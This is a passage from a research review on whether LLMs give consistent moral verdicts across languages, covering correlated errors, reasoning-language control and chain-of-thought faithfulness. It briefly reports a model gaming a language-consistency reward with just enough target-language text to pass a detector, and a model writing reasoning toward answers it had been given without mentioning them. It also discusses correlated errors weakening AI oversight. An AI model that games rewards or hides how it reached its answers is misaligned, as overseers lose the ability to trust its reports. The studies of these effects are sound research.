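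Differences can also cancel out. Suppose the Chinese version of the diary question uses 偷看 ("to look secretly"), and the implied secrecy raises its severity from 0.55 to 0.65. The model now answers "wrong" in both languages, because the higher severity in Chinese offsets the higher cut-off. The answers agree even though the model reads the question differently in Chinese and judges it less strictly.

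### When conflicting verdicts may both be reasonable

If a model says Canada's capital is Ottawa in English and Toronto in Chinese, the Chinese answer is wrong, and researchers can look for the layer where the error arose. Conflicting moral judgments might also come from an error, such as a misread sentence. But they might instead reflect a difference in strictness where neither standard is clearly mistaken, or a sensible response to different circumstances.

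Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, argues for the last possibility. Evading tax is plainly wrong where the money pays for public services, but it may be more defensible where officials steal it. A model that learned Danish and Bengali from people with different experiences of government might judge such acts differently in the two languages, and there would be a reason for the difference.

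The evidence that models do this is mixed. Powdthavee had six models rate the acceptability of various acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages. When the scenarios openly mentioned failing institutions, ratings varied no more between languages than for private matters such as deceiving a friend. When the scenarios only hinted at the institutions, ratings varied significantly more than for private matters. But the main planned comparison, between the hinted and open versions, was not significant (p = 0.086). Differences between languages were not significantly related to the quality of institutions either, except in an exploratory analysis that excluded Chinese. The effects were also small, with standard deviations between languages of 0.04 to 0.34 points in the hinted scenarios.

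Even if the effect is real, a language is a poor guide to someone's circumstances, since a person who writes in Bengali may pay taxes in Denmark. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) offers a way to separate the two. It keeps the user's identity u and the question x fixed, and counts it as a failure if

M(u, x, ℓ₁) ≠ M(u, x, ℓ₂)

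where M is the model's answer and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are two languages. A user who says they live in Copenhagen should get the same verdict on tax evasion in Danish and in Bengali, because the tax authority is the same. If the verdict changes anyway, local circumstances can't justify it. That would not show which verdict was right, since a model could be too strict in one language or too lenient in the other.

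## How shared errors limit what agreement between languages shows

Ludwig Wittgenstein writes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". He gives the example of someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to picture the page of the timetable. The picture can't confirm the memory unless there is some way to test the picture itself. Relying on an untested picture is like buying several copies of the same morning paper to check a story that appears in all of them.

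When a model gives the same verdict in Chinese and English, the match can suggest that it didn't misread either version of the question. Whether the match also supports the verdict itself depends on how often the model is wrong in both languages at once, which is easiest to work out for questions with an accepted answer.

### Two languages and a yes-or-no question

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Chinese. If its errors in the two languages are independent, both answers are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the languages agree on 68% of questions. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

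0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%

If the languages share the whole computation, they agree on everything, and the probability stays at 80%.

There are also cases in between. Two newspapers might report local news themselves but take their foreign news from the same agency. Suppose 70% of questions go through a path that the languages share, and the model handles the rest independently in each language:

both right = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.752

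both wrong = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.152

Agreement is now right with probability 0.752 / (0.752 + 0.152), or about 83%. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for questions with four options, assuming that independent errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones:

| Questions on the shared path | Yes-or-no questions on which the languages agree | Accuracy when they agree, yes or no | Accuracy when they agree, four options |
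|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% | 98% |
| 30% | 78% | 89% | 91% |
| 70% | 90% | 83% | 84% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The more the languages share, the more often their answers agree, and the less evidence each agreement gives that the answer is right. In this example, matching answers are wrong almost three times as often in a model with 90% cross-lingual agreement as in one with 68%, even though the first model looks more reliable.

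Moral verdicts usually have only two values, so the figures for yes-or-no questions are the relevant ones for the diary.

Errors can also coincide because some questions are hard in every language. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% of the time on the other half, with independent errors within each half. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, but the answers on which the languages agree are right 91% of the time instead of 94%, and only 78% of the time on the hard half. Coinciding errors therefore make agreement weaker evidence whatever their cause, especially on difficult questions, but they don't prove that the languages share a pipeline.

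### How many votes ten languages are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to measure how much a panel of models loses when its members make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two voters, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. (In the newspaper example, r is simply the share of questions on the shared path.) If each vote has variance σ², the average of k votes has variance

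σ² (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If errors in ten languages have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the ten languages count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent votes. Adding more languages barely helps, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.67 here. The 0.6 is illustrative, but measured correlations between models are not far below it.

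Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task.

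*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the formula to 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping, and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added little compared with a new family. Translating a question is in some ways like rewording the prompt, because the model stays the same, so 0.53 is the more natural guess for the error correlation between two languages. However, a translation changes much more of the text than a rewording does.

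A single figure for a whole panel can hide where an extra vote matters. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of seven models scored candidate solutions, and the researchers replaced one model's vote with a separate check. The effective number of votes didn't measurably change, but the panel became more accurate, entirely on items where it had been closely divided. A second language might likewise add little on average and still help with borderline questions such as the diary, though verdicts on these questions also change most easily by chance.

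### Do languages make different mistakes?

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tested whether asking a model a question in another language adds more than repeating it in the same one. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B a sentence and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. For one set of questions, about cause and effect, they counted an item as solved if at least one of several verdicts was right. Repeating the question in one language soon stopped adding solved items, but each additional language kept adding more, so the model's verdicts on these questions were not simply copied from one language to another.

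This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only two possible verdicts, any disagreement guarantees that one of them is right. Four random guesses would include the right verdict 94% of the time. The result does show that Qwen's verdicts vary more between languages than between repeated runs in one language, which could mean that each language contributes some knowledge or that some of them add noise.

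Majority voting across languages, which should help to distinguish these, did badly. It reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0%, about what guessing would achieve, on the questions about cause and effect, and from 67.0% to 50.4% on Wino-X, which tests what a pronoun refers to. On the other four sets of questions, voting raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

A majority vote among three languages can be no better than guessing, even when at least one is right on most questions, because the other two can make the same mistake and outvote it. Suppose all three languages are right on half the questions and only one is right on the other half. At least one language is then always right and average accuracy is 67%, but the majority is right only half the time. These figures are very close to the Wino-X results, although other patterns could produce them too.

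Fu and Lu had more success when they showed the model its conflicting verdicts, with the reasons it had given for each, and asked it to judge again. Accuracy rose to 63.4% on cause and effect and 72.9% on Wino-X, compared with 60.7% and 68.8% when the model reconsidered using only the original language. This is better evidence that the other languages help, though some of the gain may come from having more judgments to reconsider. Accuracy peaked after three rounds, but further rounds still made the verdicts more consistent across languages.

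Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, found a similar gap between what a set of answers contains and what a vote can extract from it. They translated difficult science questions into as many as 17 languages and compared the answers with repeated and paraphrased English questions. With 17 answers each, at least one was right about eight points more often with the translations. The advantage was smaller with four randomly chosen languages, and it disappeared in a vote:

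| Model | At least one of four right: English repeats | At least one of four right: four languages | Majority right: English repeats | Majority right: four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.9% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 74.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

Gao and colleagues describe the result as a high upper bound for reasoning in many languages, with accuracy rising from about 45% to about 90%. But the questions have four options, so 17 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Only the comparison with English repeats and paraphrases is informative, and it suggests that errors are less alike across languages than within English. Translation quality made little difference, since Google Translate produced about the same upper bound as human translators.

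Voting has worked better on school mathematics. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency*, tested Gemma 2 9B on 250 word problems. A vote over one answer in each of 11 languages was right on 90.8% of them, against 88.0% for a vote over ten English answers. Arithmetic suits voting because the right answer is a single number and wrong answers can be almost any number, so a wrong answer in one language usually adds no support to a wrong answer in another. With a yes-or-no verdict, every wrong vote supports the same wrong answer.

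The gain is also only seven problems out of 250. Elsewhere in the same study, the vote over English answers scored 71.6% instead of 88.0% with the same model and problems, because the researchers used different software to extract the final number. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found both extraction problems and mistranslated questions in this collection, including one where "Tuesday" had become "Thursday". A vote across languages can correct for a mistranslation because the other versions don't contain it. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting errors in individual translations rather than from separate attempts at the problem.

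A model can also give the same wrong answer in several languages. *FirmCORe* (2026) tested models on possible collaborations between companies, using questions in Chinese and a second language. Each answer had four parts and counted as wrong if any part was wrong. Three Qwen models gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 21.5% to 26.2% of questions. Gemma 3 12B did so for 38.8%, and gave two different wrong answers for another 43.3%. When Gemma was wrong in both languages, its answers were identical almost half the time. Many of these identical answers could have only one wrong part, but independent mistakes should still match less often in four-part answers than in yes-or-no answers.

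Comparing the reasons a model writes might show whether two matching answers are independent. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons written by six models in seven languages. They used only pairs of correct answers, matched the written steps sentence by sentence, and scored their similarity on a scale where 0 means unrelated sentences and 1 means roughly a translation. The average scores were between 0.50 and 0.63. Explanations were more alike between two English wordings of a question than between English and another language.

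Different explanations make it less likely that the model wrote out one argument twice. But they don't show that it made two judgments because, as Sun and colleagues stress, written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The study also doesn't measure how often different explanations lead to the same mistake, since it excluded wrong answers.

Some training methods would make agreement between languages even less informative. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) proposes training a model so that its answers in each language match the combined distribution of its answers in all of them. This may benefit users, whose answers would no longer depend on their language. But if the model makes the same mistake in most languages, the training will spread it to the rest. A later check for agreement would mostly measure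 whether the training had worked.

### Different models also share mistakes

Asking several models, instead of one model in several languages, does not avoid shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did accurate models from different developers.

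Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing in common, so the measure compares observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

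Goel and colleagues' full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. For two languages with 70% of questions on a shared path, the simple version gives (0.904 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.7, exactly the shared portion. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Neither study tested whether the same holds for the languages of a single model. If it does, better multilingual models will give the same answer in different languages more often, and their remaining errors will be harder to catch by asking in another language.

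Under explanation D, a model judges separately in each language after similar training. These results show that separate judgments do not guarantee independent errors, because separately built models share no computation and still make many of the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what this means when one model checks another. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability

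p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues used probes on the hidden states of 15 models to read whether each model treated a claim as true, then compared the models in pairs. Choosing two models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

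The formula helps explain why diversity helps so little. When both error rates are 20%, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A model's errors in a language it handles poorly may be more independent of its errors in English, but they are also more frequent, which can cancel the benefit.

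It may be possible to choose a better panel. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. Majority votes by panels of five models chosen for diversity on this measure were wrong about a tenth less often than votes by panels of similar ability. The method would be hard to use for choosing languages, because a compression program would find few shared patterns in Chinese and English text, even when one is a translation of the other.

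### What counts as an error without an answer key

All these calculations require researchers to know which answers are wrong. For the diary question, what counts as an error depends partly on one's view of ethics. If there are moral facts, a verdict can be false even though nobody can look up the truth. If there are none, a verdict can still rest on a misreading of the case, contradict the model's other verdicts, or fail to follow from a principle the model has just endorsed. Researchers can look for these last three mistakes whichever view is correct.

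Human ratings are a common substitute for an answer key. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared models' judgments of short moral stories in several languages with published ratings from English speakers. When the models answered in a full sentence, the average correlation was 0.63. According to the paper, this figure doesn't measure whether the judgments are correct or how well they represent a culture. If a model's verdict in Hindi differs from the English speakers' ratings, it might be a mistake, or it might be what most Hindi speakers would say.

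Human ratings can also make models' errors look more correlated than they are. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and defined each model's error as its rating minus a person's, though they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. If the person was unusually harsh about one résumé, every model's rating will seem too high. If the random variation in the human ratings is as large as each model's own, two models with independent errors will appear to have an error correlation of 0.5.

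Averaging over many raters reduces this problem, and Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people. On the items where at least 80 of them agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent votes, so disputed labels can't explain most of the correlation there. Raters would probably split much more evenly on a moral dilemma, so it would be hard to justify calling the minority's answer an error.

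Gorbett and colleagues extend consistency checks to pairs of models, which reveals some shared errors without an answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check proves that at least 6% of the pairs contain a shared error. It can't detect the shared errors in the other 4 pairs, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

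The same check could work across languages. A researcher could ask in English and in Chinese whether the parent wronged the daughter and, separately, whether the parent did nothing wrong. If the model agreed with both statements in both languages, it would be wrong at least once in each language, whichever verdict is right. The researcher would need to word the questions carefully, because a "yes" to a negative question can mean different things. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, switching to negative questions reduced the correlation with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.25 when the researchers read the verdict from preset answer words, but left it at 0.63 when they read full sentences. The check also can't detect a model that is consistently too harsh on parents in every language, which may be the error we care about most.

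Researchers can detect some consistent errors by planting mistakes in the test cases. For example, a story about a parent who reads a girl's diary might say that the diary was in a locked drawer, while a summary at the end says that she left it open on the kitchen table. If the model excuses the parent because the diary was lying open, it has made an error, whichever view of privacy is right. With a few hundred such cases, researchers could estimate how strongly errors correlate between English and Chinese. Some planted mistakes will be easier to miss than others, so researchers should also test a second, unrelated model to see how much of the correlation comes from difficulty alone.

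When people disagree about a premise, such as whether a parent's authority extends to a child's private writing, a researcher can't mark the model wrong for taking either side. But a prompt can tell the model to assume that parents may read anything their children write and that nothing else in the case counts against the parent. If the model still judges that the parent acted wrongly, it has made a reasoning mistake. Without such an instruction, the researcher can record which side the model takes when it explains its verdict. If the model takes the same side in ten languages without mentioning the disagreement, all ten verdicts depend on one unexamined assumption.

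Settled law is the closest thing to a real answer key for normative questions. German criminal law, for instance, makes it an offence to open a sealed letter addressed to someone else without authorisation. A question about someone in Hamburg who opens a neighbour's letter should get the same answer in Hindi as in German, because the place determines the law. However, a model may simply have memorised a well-known rule, and easy cases produce too few errors to analyse. At 95% accuracy, 200 cases would yield about ten errors in each language, and if the errors were independent, two languages would both be wrong on an average of only 0.5 cases. Researchers would need cases with difficult facts but an undisputed outcome.

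A correlation measured on any of these substitutes may not hold for real dilemmas. Planted mistakes, for example, mainly test how a model reads a case. If the languages share only that step, as in explanation C, they weigh privacy against protection separately. A high correlation on planted mistakes would then lead us to underestimate how much independent support the matching verdicts give to that weighing.

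## The language a model reasons in, and how it is controlled

When a model reasons in English about a Hindi question, the computation in its hidden states could be English-like, language-neutral or specific to Hindi. We can't infer which from the input language or the reasoning language, although people often take English reasoning as proof that a model "thinks in English". The reasoning language is visible and fairly easy to change, but changing it may not change the form of the internal computation.

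The reasoning language can matter even if the internal computation works identically in every language, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. For a question q, reasoning steps r₁ to r_T and a verdict v,

P(r, v | q) = P(r₁ | q) × P(r₂ | q, r₁) × … × P(v | q, r₁, …, r_T)

Even if the same layers compute every factor the same way in every language, a model reasoning in Chinese might write 偷看 ("read secretly") in its first sentence where in English it would write "read". Every later step, including the verdict, would then have the secrecy in its input.

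*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by swapping that reasoning between languages. A 14-billion-parameter model first worked through school maths problems. It then received each problem in one language with the reasoning it had written in another, and had to answer immediately. Accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu reasoning, and accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese reasoning. The language of the question also had some effect. With the same Swahili reasoning, accuracy was 33% on English questions and 26% on Swahili ones.

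They also changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning. One 32-billion-parameter model copied the changed number into its answer on 40–61% of problems in ten languages, but on only 12% in English. Two Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language, perhaps because the problems were in their training data. How much the written reasoning determines the answer therefore depends a lot on the model.

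### Instructions and opening phrases

Telling a model which language to reason in often fails. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models questions in 11 languages and told them which language to think in. When R1-Distill 32B, a model from DeepSeek, was given competition maths problems in French and told to think in French, about 97% of its reasoning was in English. When it was given Japanese questions and told to think in Japanese, about 80% of its reasoning was in Chinese and 9% in Japanese.

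A prefilled opening phrase works much better. The researcher writes the first words of the model's reasoning and lets it continue. Qi and colleagues used "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language, all translated into that language. A model that has learned to continue text will usually stay in the same language. The results for the two largest models, averaged over all 11 languages, were:

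| Model | Questions | Used the requested language: instruction | Used it: opening phrase | Accuracy: instruction | Accuracy: opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 32B | Competition maths | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Graduate-level science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | School maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | Competition maths | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
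| Skywork-OR1 32B | Graduate-level science | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | School maths | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

On competition maths, both models gave about a third fewer correct answers. Scores on school maths changed little, but the models had already mostly obeyed the instruction there, so the opening phrase had less to change.

The loss of accuracy also varies across languages. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), an opening phrase barely changed a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy in seven well-resourced languages (91.2% when it reasoned in English, 91.3% with the phrase). In Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.7%.

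The evidence for Hindi is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues replaced an instruction with an opening phrase on general-knowledge questions, accuracy in Hindi fell in six of eight models. But two of the three largest models gained accuracy, and the third lost no more than a point. The version of Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did 73% of its reasoning in Hindi, up from 4%, and its accuracy rose from 65% to 75%.

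### Training a model to reason in another language

Fine-tuning can make a model reason in a chosen language without a prompt trick. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated maths solutions per language. It then reasoned in Thai and Telugu almost every time it was told to, and in Japanese about 80% of the time. Accuracy fell, and using 250 examples instead recovered little of the loss.

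In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) used far more data, over 2.5 million translated examples per language. They fine-tuned two small models that had reasoned only in English, then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for both correct answers and reasoning in the right language. Both models came to reason entirely in the target language. They matched or beat their original scores in German and Italian but did worse in Spanish and French. Reinforcement learning reversed less of this decline than the paper suggests. One model's French score fell from 64.5 to 60.9 after fine-tuning and recovered only to 61.8.

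*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that adding a reward for language consistency lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training text. Models can also exploit such a reward. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), a model learned to reason in a mixture of English and Chinese with just enough of the target language to pass the language detector.

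Reinforcement learning also requires the model to produce the rewarded behavior at least occasionally. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, tried to make Qwen3 8B reason in Japanese with reinforcement learning. After 4,000 training steps, 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese, and after 15,000 steps it was still 6. The model reasoned in Japanese too rarely for the reward to have much effect.

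The same recipe worked within a few hundred steps on Swallow, a version of Qwen3 8B with extra pretraining on Japanese text. The resulting model reasoned in Japanese on every question in eight tests, including those in English. Swallow itself had done so on 0–25% of questions in the English tests and 53–73% in the Japanese ones. (Jinnai counted any text with at least one hiragana character, a loose criterion, but examples of the model's reasoning are in Japanese throughout.)

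Models can now be made to reason in a chosen language more reliably than Qi and colleagues found a year earlier, but the loss of accuracy has shrunk less. Jinnai's model was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests but trailed them on Japanese versions of the science and maths tests, possibly because most of its training problems were in English. It did not become better at judging Japanese situations either. It scored 86.7% on a Japanese test of everyday morality, against 88.3% for Swallow, and 72.2% on a translated English one, against 75.9%. The lower scores on both tests suggest that heavy training on maths and code had weakened its social judgment in general. Jinnai concludes that capability alone does not yet justify reasoning in Japanese.

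Jinnai and Gurgurov et al. compare their models with the ones they started from, not with models that had the same extra training in English. Their comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of the language itself. Even if the scores are equal, the language could have lowered performance and the extra training made up for it.

### Slipping back when problems get harder

A model that reasons in the requested language on easy problems may not do so on harder ones. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models maths problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the language of the question. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned in Bengali on 97.9% of the easiest problems and on 1.6% at the next level. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%, even though the problems were harder. In Swahili,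 the share fell from 89.9% to 1.9% and accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%.

Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model did better because it had switched to a stronger language. This behavior varies by language and model. The same DeepSeek model declined only gradually in Russian, from 97.1% to 86.7%, and a larger Qwen3 model never reasoned in Arabic at any level.

If hard moral questions have the same effect, a study that compares easy and hard dilemmas in Bengali may be comparing Bengali reasoning with English reasoning. Researchers need to check the language of each reasoning text, since instructing a model to reason in a language doesn't guarantee that it will.

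### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for reasoning that happens in the hidden states before it appears in the text. They used opening phrases to make three DeepSeek models reason in 11 languages, cut off the reasoning at various points, and asked for the answer immediately. Their score for hidden reasoning is

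∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

where r is the fraction of the reasoning that the model can see, a(r) is its accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that the visible text already contains. The score is high when a model answers correctly before it has written the answer down.

On school maths, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and French, 0.44 in Bengali, and 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. In several well-resourced languages, it got about a fifth of the problems right with no written reasoning. On competition maths, its score fell to 0.06 in English and at most 0.04 in other languages.

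These differences reflect both how early a model finds the answer and how often it finds it at all. A model that solved 90% of problems in one language and 45% in another would score twice as high in the first, even if it worked at the same pace in both. Differences in how often the model finds the answer probably explain some of the gap between English and Swahili.

Memorisation may also explain some early answers. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each problem that the models had solved without written reasoning. The largest model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 27–47% of the changed problems, depending on the language. However, it solved 76–91% of reworded problems without written reasoning, so it was not relying only on the original wording.

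Liu and colleagues then compared hidden states at matching points in the reasoning. The states for well-resourced languages, including Chinese and Russian, were the most similar to the English ones, while Japanese and Telugu states were less similar. German states stayed close to the English ones even when the model got the problem wrong, so the similarity did not come only from reaching the correct answer. The logit lens also showed the correct number rising through the layers in much the same way in every language.

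Liu and colleagues interpret this similarity as hidden reasoning along an English-centred path, but it doesn't show that English is the centre. A model represents the languages it has learned best more accurately, and accurate representations of the same problem should resemble each other, whichever language we choose as the reference.

### What a Hindi chain of thought records

Hindi was not among the 11 languages. If it behaves like Bengali, the model will sometimes have its answer well before the Hindi text reaches it, and the text may then give reasons for a conclusion already made. On a harder question, the model may rely more on the text to reach its answer, but the hidden states behind the Hindi words could still be English-like or language-neutral. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) argues, without reporting any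 measurement, that fluent reasoning in another language may rest on English-centred concepts.

Jinnai's logit-lens results show how hard this is to settle. At the first word of the reasoning, the model that reasons in Japanese and its parent, Swallow, had similar profiles through most of their layers. The profiles differed only in the last few layers, where Swallow's shifted to English. Jinnai takes the non-English words in earlier layers as a sign that the change goes deeper than the output. But Swallow also has these words and still writes in English, so they can't explain why the other model writes in Japanese.

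Training can also add text to the reasoning that has little to do with solving the problem. Jinnai's model began 84.8% of its reasoning texts with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem, probably because an early reward required a minimum length. To generate more training examples, Jinnai gave the correct answers to a version of the model still in development. It wrote reasoning that appeared to work towards those answers and never mentioned that they had been provided.

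A Hindi chain of thought about the diary is therefore good evidence of what was in the model's input when it gave the verdict. If the model wrote that the girl was in danger, later steps could draw on that. The chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the model weighed the danger in Hindi, or that it did so while writing. A one-word verdict needs less working out than a competition problem, so the model might well settle on it early, although all the evidence that models settle on answers early comes from maths.

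### New judgments or added noise?

Changing the reasoning language also changes how varied a model's answers are. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked four models open-ended questions in English. An opening phrase made each model think in one of 15 languages, and a second phrase made it answer in English. They collected 15 answers per question and counted the distinct ones, using another model to judge which answers were equivalent.

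Qwen3 8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers out of 15 when it thought in English, an average of 5.4 when it thought in one of the other languages, and 6.6 when it used each language once. Across the four models, thinking in another language instead of English raised the share of distinct answers by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points on one set of 100 questions and by 0.5 to 6.6 on another. On the first set, ratings of answer quality fell by only one or two points out of 100. The gain in distinct answers was larger for languages such as Hebrew, where the model's hidden states were farther from those for English (correlations between 0.72 and 0.88).

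They also used multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, scoring the spread of the answers from 0 (always the same) to 100 (evenly spread over the options):

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking in English | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| English with more randomness | 39.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| Asking for novel answers | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
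| Translating the question into 15 languages | 52.0 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 67.2 |
| Thinking in 15 languages | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Thinking in 15 languages gave the widest spread in three of the four models. Extra randomness in sampling did little to widen the spread in the Qwen models, so randomness alone doesn't explain the effect of language. But a high score doesn't show that a model has many value systems, because a model that picked its answers at random would score close to 100.

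The entropy formula that Labat and colleagues used shows what is missing. If R is the answer and L is the reasoning language, the total spread splits into two parts:

H(R) = H(R | L) + I(R; L)

H(R | L) is the variation that remains within each language, and I(R; L) is the part that depends on which language the model used. Suppose one model agrees with a statement half the time in English and half the time in Hebrew. Its answers have one bit of entropy, all of it within the languages. A second model always agrees in English and always disagrees in Hebrew. Unlike the first, it has a stable view in each language, so its one bit of entropy comes entirely from the choice of language.

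Xu and Zhang sampled each language once per survey question, so their survey results can't separate random variation from differences between languages. The answers to their open-ended questions suggest that both add variety. Answers varied more within a single non-English language than within English, which fits added noise, perhaps because the models are less confident in those languages. Mixing languages produced more variety than the average non-English language did alone, which suggests that answers also differ somewhat from one language to another.

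A model that misinterprets its Hebrew reasoning in the same way every time would give a stable but different answer from the one it gives when reasoning in English, without making a new judgment. To count as a new judgment, the difference should follow from considerations that appear in the Hebrew reasoning but not in the English, and it should disappear when those considerations are removed.

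## How the reasoning language changes moral verdicts

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie give the example of a wealthy couple who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and he has dated her for only six months. A model condemned the couple when it read the story and reasoned in English, but sided with them when it did both in Chinese. This ordinary comparison can't show whether the language of the story or the language of the reasoning changed the verdict, so they also tested an English story with Chinese reasoning and a Chinese story with English reasoning. In this example, the verdict followed the reasoning language each time.

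### Four combinations of languages

The full experiment used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 that the researchers adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Language models translated each set into the other language. The tested model read a story, answered "Y" if the author had acted wrongly or "N" if not, and then explained its answer.

A separate instruction specified the reasoning language. The Chinese version began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" and required all reasoning and output to be in Chinese. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, completed all four conditions.

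Let Y(s, r) be the share of authors a model condemns when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r. The effect of the reasoning language is

Δ_reasoning = ½ (|Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)|)

The effect of the input language is calculated the same way, with the reasoning language held fixed. For example, with English stories from Reddit, Ernie condemned 54.9% of authors under the English instruction and 33.7% under the Chinese one. With Chinese stories, the figures were 57.4% and 30.9%. Changing the reasoning language therefore moved its condemnation rate by an average of 23.9 points, while changing the input language moved it by only 2.7. Claude's rate moved by less than three points in both comparisons.

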